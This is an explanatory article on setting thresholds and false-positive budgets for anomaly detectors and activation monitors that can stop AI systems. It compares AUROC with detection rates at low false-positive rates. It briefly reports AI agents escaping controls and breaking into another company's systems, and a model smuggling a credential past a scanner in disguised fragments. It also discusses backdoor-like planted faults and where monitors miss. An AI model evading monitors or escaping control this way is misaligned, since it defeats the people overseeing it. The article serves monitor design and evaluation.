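# Operating thresholds and false-positive rates for anomaly detectors used as safety circuit breakers

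## What a detector that stops a system does

A safety circuit breaker is a detector that can automatically stop the system it monitors. It gives each input, internal state or action of the system an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning less like healthy operation, and trips when a score exceeds a set threshold. The system may then block one request, pause a task until someone has looked at it, or halt altogether. Staff can ignore an alarm from a detector that has no automatic response, but a circuit breaker that trips on healthy behaviour interrupts the system's normal work.

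The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical protection, where a breaker opens a circuit when the current exceeds a set limit. Designers of electrical fault detectors still have to choose that limit. A 2024 training method for language models is also called "circuit breakers", but it changes the model's weights so that the model itself interrupts harmful output, without a separate monitor.

### A stopping rule in use

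In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, sets out the monitoring rules that followed. Classifiers inspect the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which cost more to run and examine tool use, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With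 Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes them as "required to pause", which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

An alarm that nobody can explain within half an hour halts research just as a real intrusion would. The rate of false alarms that nobody can explain in that time therefore determines how much legitimate research is stopped.

Under that rule, an alarm still has to go through people before it leads to a pause. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Its later system, Control Room, partly meets that goal. According to a Russian-language report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model can itself send Control Room the command to stop a job, and generation ends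 at most 35 seconds after the decision. If Control Room fails during frontier research, no request to a model goes through until it recovers.

OpenAI uses a milder response for long sessions, in which a model works alone for hours or days. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole session, because single actions can look harmless. One model had smuggled a credential past a scanner by splitting it into two disguised fragments and rejoining them later. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The company made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has been tuning them since to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

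A threshold that causes too many false alarms for a circuit breaker can be sensible when a flag only triggers a second look. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which summarises a company post of 29 October 2026, reports that OpenAI tunes its first layer of activation classifiers to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms. A flag from this layer sends the activity to a reviewing model without stopping it. OpenAI's two summer statements give no false-positive rate for any of these monitors, so outsiders cannot tell how often they interrupt normal work.

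### A score built from healthy activity

OpenAI's monitors look for particular kinds of trouble, such as data theft. A pure anomaly detector is instead built only from a record of healthy activity, and it scores all other activity by its distance from that record.

One standard recipe works on activations. The builder runs the model on inputs believed to be healthy and stores the activations of one layer for each input as a list of numbers, a vector x. From these vectors the detector computes a mean μ, which is simply the average vector, and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

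d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The difference x − μ is the departure from the average. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives a departure of a given size more weight in directions where healthy activations vary less.

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 in healthy operation, with a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other nearly always is too. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94. The second point breaks the healthy pattern, but checking each activation separately would miss it because neither 2 nor −2 is unusual for either one.

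*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) also relates the distance to probability. If healthy activations follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), the negative logarithm of the probability density at x equals half the squared distance plus a constant, so inputs at a greater distance are less probable. Real activations may not be Gaussian. The distance still ranks inputs in that case, but the Gaussian does not give a reliable error rate. The paper also lists uses of the method in neural networks from 2018 onwards, mostly to catch inputs from outside the domain that a classifier was built for.

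Σ has an inverse only if the healthy examples outnumber the entries of x. The vector from a single layer of Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 entries. With too few examples, the builder has to compress the vector or adjust Σ.

To build a supervised probe, a developer collects labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a direction in activation space that separates them. In the simplest version, the direction w is the mean of the bad examples minus the mean of the good ones, and the score is the inner product of w and the activation x. The probe responds to the kind of bad behaviour in its labels and may miss other kinds, while the Mahalanobis score responds to anything unusual, including a harmless question on an unusual subject. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google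 DeepMind have both described monitors that look for misuse by people, using probes first and then a language model to check what the probes flag.

With either kind of score the output is one number per input, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Three sets of data and two rates

Building and testing a breaker requires three sets of data. The builder uses the reference set to construct the score, for instance by computing μ and Σ. This set contains only healthy data for a pure anomaly detector, but a supervised probe also needs labelled examples of trouble. The calibration set is separate healthy data used only to set the threshold. The test set contains healthy and anomalous examples that were not used in either step, and is used to measure the finished detector's performance.

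On the test set every example ends in one of four ways. An anomalous one can trip the detector, which is a true positive, or slip through, which is a miss. A healthy one can pass, as it should, or cause a false trip. Two rates sum this up:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of false trips divided by the number of healthy examples.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the number of anomalous examples that trip the detector divided by the number of anomalous examples.

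An invented test set contains ten healthy and five anomalous requests. The healthy requests score 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.6. The anomalous ones score 1.6, 2.5, 3.1, 4.0 and 5.2.

| Threshold | Healthy scores above it | Anomalous scores above it | FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 | none | 4.0, 5.2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1, 4.0, 5.2 | 10% | 60% |
| 2.4 | 2.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 3.1, 4.0, 5.2 | 20% | 80% |
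| 1.5 | 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.8, 3.6 | all five | 50% | 100% |

Each row is an operating point, the FPR and TPR of the same detector at one threshold. At 3.8, the detector never stops healthy requests but misses most of the unhealthy ones. At 1.5, it catches all the unhealthy requests but also blocks half of the healthy ones. The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of trips that are false. At a threshold of 3.0, the FPR is 10%, but 25% of the trips are false, because one of the four requests that tripped the detector was healthy.

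The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the threshold is so high that nothing trips the detector, to the upper right, where everything does. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. Here, the anomalous score 1.6 is above five of the ten healthy scores, 2.5 is above eight, 3.1 is above nine, and 4.0 and 5.2 are above all ten. The anomalous score is therefore higher in 42 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A score that carried no information would have an AUROC near 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that no operator would accept.

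### The score on "quirky" language models

Researchers have tested the Mahalanobis score on language models with a known, planted fault. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, they trained the models to call a sum true in "Bob" prompts when its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

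Their detector's reference set contained only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, so it had no examples of Bob. They trained a probe on each layer to predict whether a statement was true, and gave the detector all the probes' outputs as one vector per question, rather than raw activations. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter of each dataset. With the supervised probes, the AUROC averaged between 0.92 and 0.95 across datasets and reached 1 on several arithmetic tasks. The weaker results came mostly from datasets where the models behaved almost the same for Bob as for Alice.

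Those results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because one name marked every anomaly. A detector could do well by registering that the prompt did not say "Alice", without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. With the extra names, detection on Mistral 7B was no better on any dataset except modular addition, and it was much worse on many of them.

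They also fitted the mean and covariance to the activations themselves, layer by layer. The average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat more capable model. These averages are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.95, because the features, models and names all differ. Results also varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average across all their detectors was 0.93 for addition but 0.53 for judging the sentiment of reviews, which is hardly better than guessing, although the model had learned the planted behaviour there. Changing the formula helped little. A detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the healthy data had results that correlated at 0.97 with the Mahalanobis detector's across datasets and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective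 across all models and tasks".

Both papers report AUROC. Mallen and colleagues explain in a footnote that this is standard practice in anomaly detection and avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold. In practice, they add, the threshold would have to depend on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives. They also expect difficulty setting a threshold for their own detector, because its reference set contains only easy questions and the detector would have to treat Alice's truthful answers to hard questions as normal.

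## Why the area under the ROC curve does not show whether a detector is usable

A circuit breaker runs at one threshold. Because false trips interrupt healthy work, that threshold has to give a low false-positive rate, which puts it at the far left of the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) averages over the whole curve, so two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the anomalies at the threshold an operator would choose.

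An operator can set two thresholds on the same score instead of one, with a lower threshold that sends an activity to a reviewer and a higher one that stops it. The operator can move either threshold later, but the system still has only two operating points at any one time. The detector's performance at other thresholds has no effect on the system.

The operator sets a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept, before choosing the threshold. How far left the operating point lies on the ROC curve depends on this budget. A budget of 10% may be tolerable for a flag that only triggers a second look, but it is hardly tolerable for a circuit breaker. The budget needs to be lower still when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector of hijacked AI agents had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised about 12 false alerts for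 every true one at an attack rate of 2%.

The claim about averaging follows from the definition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which covers monitors for robots, writes the area as an integral of the TPR over the FPR:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du, where u is the FPR

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the average true-positive rate (TPR) obtained by repeatedly picking a healthy example at random and using its score as the threshold. Thresholds set this way give an average false-positive rate (FPR) of about 50%. At least half of the AUROC comes from FPRs above 50%, because the TPR never falls as the FPR rises. FPRs below 1% cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

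It follows that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing at a 1% FPR. This happens if 1% of the healthy examples score above every anomaly and the other 99% score below every anomaly. In general, for a budget α, the AUROC guarantees only that

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α

At a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a true-positive rate (TPR) of at least 90% and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees at least 50%, but an AUROC of 0.99 or less does not guarantee a TPR above zero. At a 0.1% FPR, only an AUROC above 0.999 guarantees a TPR above zero. The TPR also cannot exceed AUROC/(1 − α), where α is the FPR, so at a 1% FPR an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any TPR from 0 to 96%. The average AUROC of 0.816 that Johnston and colleagues measured on Mistral 7B is compatible with any TPR from 0 to 82% at the same FPR.

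### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Those limits come from extreme curves, but quite ordinary scores can also differ a great deal. Suppose healthy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalous scores a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random healthy one is then also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

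AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.95 requires μ = 1.645 × √(1 + σ²), which is 1.84 when σ is 0.5, 2.33 when σ is 1 and 3.68 when σ is 2. At a threshold t, the TPR is Φ((μ − t)/σ).

| FPR | Threshold | TPR, σ = 0.5 | TPR, σ = 1 | TPR, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.6% | 22.2% | 61.6% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 16.5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
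| 5% | 1.64 | 65.1% | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 86.8% | 85.2% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 97.7% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

With σ = 0.5, the anomalous scores cluster around 1.84, above most healthy scores but below the threshold of 2.33 that a 1% FPR requires. Only one anomaly in six exceeds that threshold, and at a 0.1% FPR only about one in 160 is detected. With σ = 2, some anomalies score in the healthy range, but many score far above it, and a stricter threshold still catches most of those.

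At an FPR of 10%, the three detectors' true-positive rates are within about three percentage points of each other. The curves cross at FPRs between 9% and 17%, and by 20% the detectors' order has reversed. Above the crossings, where the FPR is too high for a breaker to run, the σ = 0.5 detector makes up all the area it lost at lower FPRs.

The argument against AUROC depends on the ROC curves crossing. If one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, it has the higher AUROC and is better at every false-positive budget. With normal scores, this happens when both detectors have the same σ and one has a larger μ. *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification* (2023) says that a higher AUROC means a higher TPR for a given FPR, but this is only reliable when the curves do not cross.

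### The same dispute in privacy research

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Many papers judged these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC until *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argued that these were the wrong measures.

Their main example was a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss on a record is low, meaning that the model predicts the record well. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest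 loss it was always right. The attack was therefore good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to expose members, but average accuracy counts a correctly recognised non-member as much as a correctly identified member.

Carlini and colleagues also compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. The paper recommends plotting ROC curves with logarithmic axes, which spread out the low FPRs, and reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1%. It notes that other areas of computer security already did something similar. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the TPR at low FPRs as the usual measure in the field.

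This argument applies only partly to circuit breakers. An attacker succeeds by exposing a few people with certainty, but a breaker that caught only 0.1% of anomalies with certainty would be nearly worthless. The objection to averaging over false-positive rates that nobody would accept applies equally to attacks and breakers.

### What to measure instead

The most direct replacement for the area under the curve is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, defines this metric as TPR(τ*), where the threshold τ* is chosen so that FPR(τ*) ≤ 0.001. If 0.1% is also the highest FPR the operator will accept, this is the detection rate the operator wants to know. But it describes only one point on the curve, and detectors may rank differently at an FPR of 0.5%.

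The partial AUC covers a range of FPRs but stops at the budget. Dividing by the width of the range turns it into an average TPR:

pAUC(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α TPR(u) du

The partial AUC is a steadier measure than a single point on the ROC curve, and a developer can train a detector to maximise it. But it includes performance at thresholds stricter than the operator needs, so two detectors with the same partial AUC can still have different detection rates at the operator's false-positive budget.

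Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, keep the whole curve but give low FPRs more weight, halving the weight with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR. Half of the total weight then falls on FPRs below 5%, but only 13% on FPRs below 1%, so most of it still falls on FPRs too high for a strict breaker. The weighting does change some rankings. They tested two detectors of machine-written text, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on human texts that Llama 3.1 8B had reworded. Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC (0.954 against 0.946) but a lower weighted score (0.740 against 0.803).

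A fourth measure, FPR95, comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a classifier was built for. It stands for "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", which is easy to misread because most of that literature counts normal inputs as the positive class. *In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the share of abnormal inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) labels the classes the same way.

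If a circuit breaker accepts 95% of healthy inputs, its FPR is 5%. FPR95 is then its miss rate at that FPR, or 1 − TPR. Even specialists describe this metric loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the usual definition but then links FPR95 to the model's tendency to raise false alarms, although the definition fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% for every detector.

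Some papers do use the opposite labels. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, anomalies are the positive class. Its FPR95 is the share of healthy data that sets off the detector when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. For the three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95, the two versions of FPR95 give opposite rankings:

| Measure | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
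| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 16.5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR, as an average TPR | 7.3% | 37.5% | 69.2% |
| FPR95 with healthy inputs as positives (lower is better) | 34.9% | 24.8% | 15.5% |
| FPR95 with anomalies as positives (lower is better) | 15.5% | 24.8% | 34.9% |

The version with healthy inputs as positives is closer to an operator's problem because it fixes the FPR and counts the misses. But at 5%, it still allows one false trip in every 20 healthy inputs. The other version gives the FPR when the detector catches nearly all anomalies. For the σ = 0.5 detector, that FPR is 15.5%, which looks good in a comparison but is far above what a breaker could use.

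### Reasoning models as detectors

Real detectors show the same conflict between measures. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether a prompt or reply was safe, and whether an answer was supported by a given document or contained a hallucination (an invented claim). The models worked in two modes, either writing out their reasoning before the verdict or giving the verdict directly. The score was the probability the model gave the word for a bad verdict, such as "Unsafe". Safe texts and supported answers take the place of healthy data here. The figures below are averages over several datasets, weighted by size.

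| Task and model | AUROC, reasoning | AUROC, direct | TPR at 1% FPR, reasoning | TPR at 1% FPR, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 0.921 | 0.889 | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.906 | 0.889 | 32.6% | 51.0% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.882 | 0.879 | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 0.858 | 0.872 | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 13.8% | 40.0% |

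Turning reasoning on raised QwQ-32B's AUROC for detecting hallucinations but reduced the share it caught at a 1% FPR, so a developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse setting for that FPR. The same reversal appears in seven of the ten models tested on that task, though six is probably the safer count. One of the seven, Lynx-70B, has an AUROC gap of under half a percentage point, and its published AUROCs and detection rates on one dataset are identical to those of the smaller Lynx-8B.

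The safety task is weaker evidence against AUROC. For seven of the nine models, AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR both favour the direct verdict, given without reasoning. Plain accuracy is misleading on this task because it can favour reasoning, as it did for the fine-tuned Llama model, which scored 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without. But AUROC is a poor guide to the size of the difference. For QwQ-32B, the AUROCs differ by only 0.014, yet at a 1% FPR the direct verdict detects about four times as much unsafe text.

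Reasoning seems to do this by making the models overconfident. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. In one example, a model gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. In another test, a Llama model without reasoning misjudged 1,095 safe texts as unsafe. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy, correcting 705 of these errors and introducing 63 new ones. But safe texts that a model scores near 1 rank among the texts that really are unsafe. Keeping the FPR at 1% requires a threshold above nearly all of these safe texts, which also excludes many of the unsafe ones.

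The way a model expresses its score matters for the same reason. Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The stated numbers ranked texts in much the same order as the token probabilities, with rank correlations averaging above 0.8. But on the safety task without reasoning, the average TPR at 1% FPR was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. On several datasets, the TPR with stated confidence was zero. This is probably because the model uses only a few round numbers. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest value, no usable threshold exists at a 1% FPR.

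Reasoning did help on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-positive rate there was already low, at 2.4% with the default threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share of hallucinations caught to 79.2%. Prompting QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also raised its TPR with reasoning on the ToxicChat dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. All the models were open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in newer systems is unknown.

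### Detection rates at a threshold fixed in advance

The TPRs in *Reasoning's Razor* come from thresholds fitted to the FPR on each dataset. An operator has to fix the threshold before seeing new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, did this for monitors of language models, using separate calibration data and FPR budgets of 5% and 10%. Gao used certified thresholds, chosen so that the true FPR is within the budget with 95% confidence. The realised FPR, measured on fresh data, should therefore usually be below the budget.

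In the first task, MUP ("Models Under Pressure"), the monitor had to recognise inputs that describe high-stakes situations. In the second, LASR, it had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B generated any text, whether the model would refuse a request. High-stakes inputs and refusals stand in for anomalies. For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used information available from the text, a probe on the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The realised FPR is in brackets.

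| Task and monitor | AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUP, text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| MUP, activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| MUP, joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| LASR, activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |

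On MUP, the AUROCs of the text monitor and the joint monitor differ by less than 0.02, but their detection rates at the 5% budget differ by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). The joint monitor has an AUROC of 0.957 and still misses more than a third of the high-stakes inputs at that budget.

Those misses are partly due to the small calibration set. MUP had only 69 healthy calibration examples, so Gao had to set the threshold at the highest of their scores to certify a 5% FPR. The joint monitor's realised FPR was 0.7%, so its 64% detection rate was measured at a much stricter operating point than 5%. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

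LASR had 372 calibration examples, and its safety margin explains less of its shortfall. Without the margin, the activation monitor's TPR at the 5% budget would have been 75% instead of 72%. At the 10% budget it would have been 81% instead of 78%, but the realised FPR would have been 11.4%, which is over the limit. Most of the misses at the 5% budget must therefore be refusals that score no higher than many ordinary requests. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor's AUROC was 0.943 and its TPRs at the two budgets were 71% and 77%, so the overlap does not account for the result.

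Gao also trained a monitor on LASR to maximise the partial AUC for FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone selecting by AUROC would have rejected a monitor that caught more refusals with fewer false alarms. However, the experiment was run after the test results were known, and when a version was trained for the 5% budget, its TPR fell from 72% to 57%. The experiment is good evidence that AUROC and detection at a budget can move in opposite directions, but much weaker evidence that training on the partial AUC produces better monitors.

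### Where AUROC is still useful

Researchers have good reason to use AUROC when they have no single false-positive budget, either because development is at an early stage or because operators have different budgets. Work on robot monitors sometimes separates evaluating a score from setting an alarm threshold. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a system called SAFE uses AUROC to assess how well its score distinguishes failures, while FAIL-Detect and FIPER raise alarms at calibrated thresholds.

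AUROC is also much less noisy than the TPR at a 1% FPR, because every pair of healthy and anomalous examples contributes to it, whereas the TPR depends heavily on a few of the highest healthy scores. With 1,000 healthy and 200 anomalous test examples, the σ = 1 detector's standard error is about 0.01 for AUROC and about six percentage points for TPR at a 1% FPR. In some fields, the low end of the curve is impractical to measure by the standard method. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* notes that a reasonable estimate there would often require training too many models.

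The choice of measure does not always matter. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same detector had the best AUROC and the best FPR95 for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly. This gives only limited support for using AUROC to choose a breaker, because FPR95 here is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. For the harder anomalies, even the best detectors had high false-alarm rates at that threshold, so the result does not show that the detector with the best AUROC would also be the best at an FPR of 1%.

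Replacing AUROC with another average would not show whether a detector is usable either. The area under the precision–recall curve, for instance, summarises the share of trips that are correct at each TPR, but it also covers all thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on computer-aided detection of early oesophageal cancer, concludes that neither area is always preferable and that the choice depends on how doctors will use the system.

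When the false-positive budget is unknown, it makes sense to report the detection rate at several low false-positive rates (FPRs), such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or to show the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. The AUROC also averages in FPRs above 20%, which no plausible budget would allow. Noise in the detection rate measured at a low FPR is a more serious difficulty, but a precise AUROC does not reduce the operator's uncertainty about the detection rate at a 1% FPR. The AUROC can be high even when that detection rate is zero, as it is for some detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

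Developers who use AUROC only as a first filter can still discard the wrong detector. For example, a monitor might always recognise one kind of attack but be unable to distinguish any other kind from healthy traffic. If that one kind makes up 60% of the attacks, the monitor's AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and its TPR at a 1% FPR is just over 60%. A developer comparing AUROCs would reject it in favour of the σ = 0.5 detector, which has an AUROC of 0.95 but catches only 16.5% of attacks at the same FPR.

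## How low the false-positive rate has to be

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how rare real anomalies are, how many units the detector checks, and the consequences of a false trip and of a miss. A rate of 1% can therefore be far too high for one system and stricter than necessary for another.

Suppose a detector checks a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is anomalous. With a TPR of 80%, it trips on 80 of the day's 100 anomalies. With an FPR of 1%, it also trips on 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy requests, so fewer than one trip in a hundred is real. The share of trips that are real is the detector's precision. Bayes' rule gives it from the two rates and the prevalence π, which is the share of all units that are anomalous:

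precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

| FPR | False trips a day | True trips a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 80 | 13.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 80 | 89% |

The table keeps the TPR at 80%, although in practice lowering the FPR would also lower the TPR. Raising the TPR would improve precision much less than lowering the FPR would. A detector that caught every anomaly at a 1% FPR would still have a precision of only 1%.

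Rearranging the formula gives the highest FPR compatible with a chosen precision P:

FPR ≤ TPR × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

For at least half of the trips to be real in this example, the FPR has to be 0.008% or lower. The number of checks does not appear in the formula, but it affects how many false trips there are. At 1,000 checks a day instead of a million, an FPR of 1% means ten false trips a day. A small team could review that many, but it would find a real anomaly only about once every 12 days.

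Sometimes the only limit an operator knows is how many trips staff can handle. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) derive the threshold from that number for detectors of unusual network traffic. One of their test systems had about 2,500 statistical models and produced about two million scores in five hours, so a slightly misplaced threshold could cause tens of thousands of alerts an hour. Their method gives each event a p-value, the probability that normal traffic produces something at least as unlikely. If the detector alerts on p-values of β or less, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of events. A team that could handle 20 alerts in those five hours would set β at 0.001%. The bound can fail once the traffic stops following the distribution that the models assume.

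### Alarms that people stop reading

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Its hypothetical example is an office with a few dozen workstations, whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At an FPR of 0.001%, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of about 67%, and one with a more realistic TPR of 70% would have a precision of 58%. At an FPR of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is.

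Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector needed a false-positive rate below about one in 100,000. The anomaly-based detectors whose published results he reviewed all had rates at least ten times that. He conceded that his figures for the number of intrusions were subjective.

His requirement also depends on the assumption that staff will start to ignore a detector once about half of its alarms are false. He wrote that nobody had tested this in computer security, although research on power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting alarms even sooner.

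Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

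The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic mode. The decline within sessions still fits Axelsson's assumption. The decline also matters for circuit breakers, because someone usually has to decide whether the system may resume, even if the breaker tripped without anyone reading the alarm. A person who has cleared a hundred false trips will probably clear the next one out of habit.

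### One detector at three attack rates

The detector of hijacked agents that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one had its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. On a test set that was about half attacks, it caught 77% of them, with an FPR of 19% and a precision of 80%. For the same detector and threshold, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* puts the precision at 7.6% when the attack rate is 2%, and at 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one, when the attack rate is 0.1%. In 11 evaluations of such detectors that the study audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

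The measured FPR also depended heavily on which harmless sessions were used. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 7.6% with the benchmark's mixture of 27% hard negatives, and 3.9% if all were hard. An operator who sets the threshold using easy traffic will therefore get far more false trips on difficult traffic.

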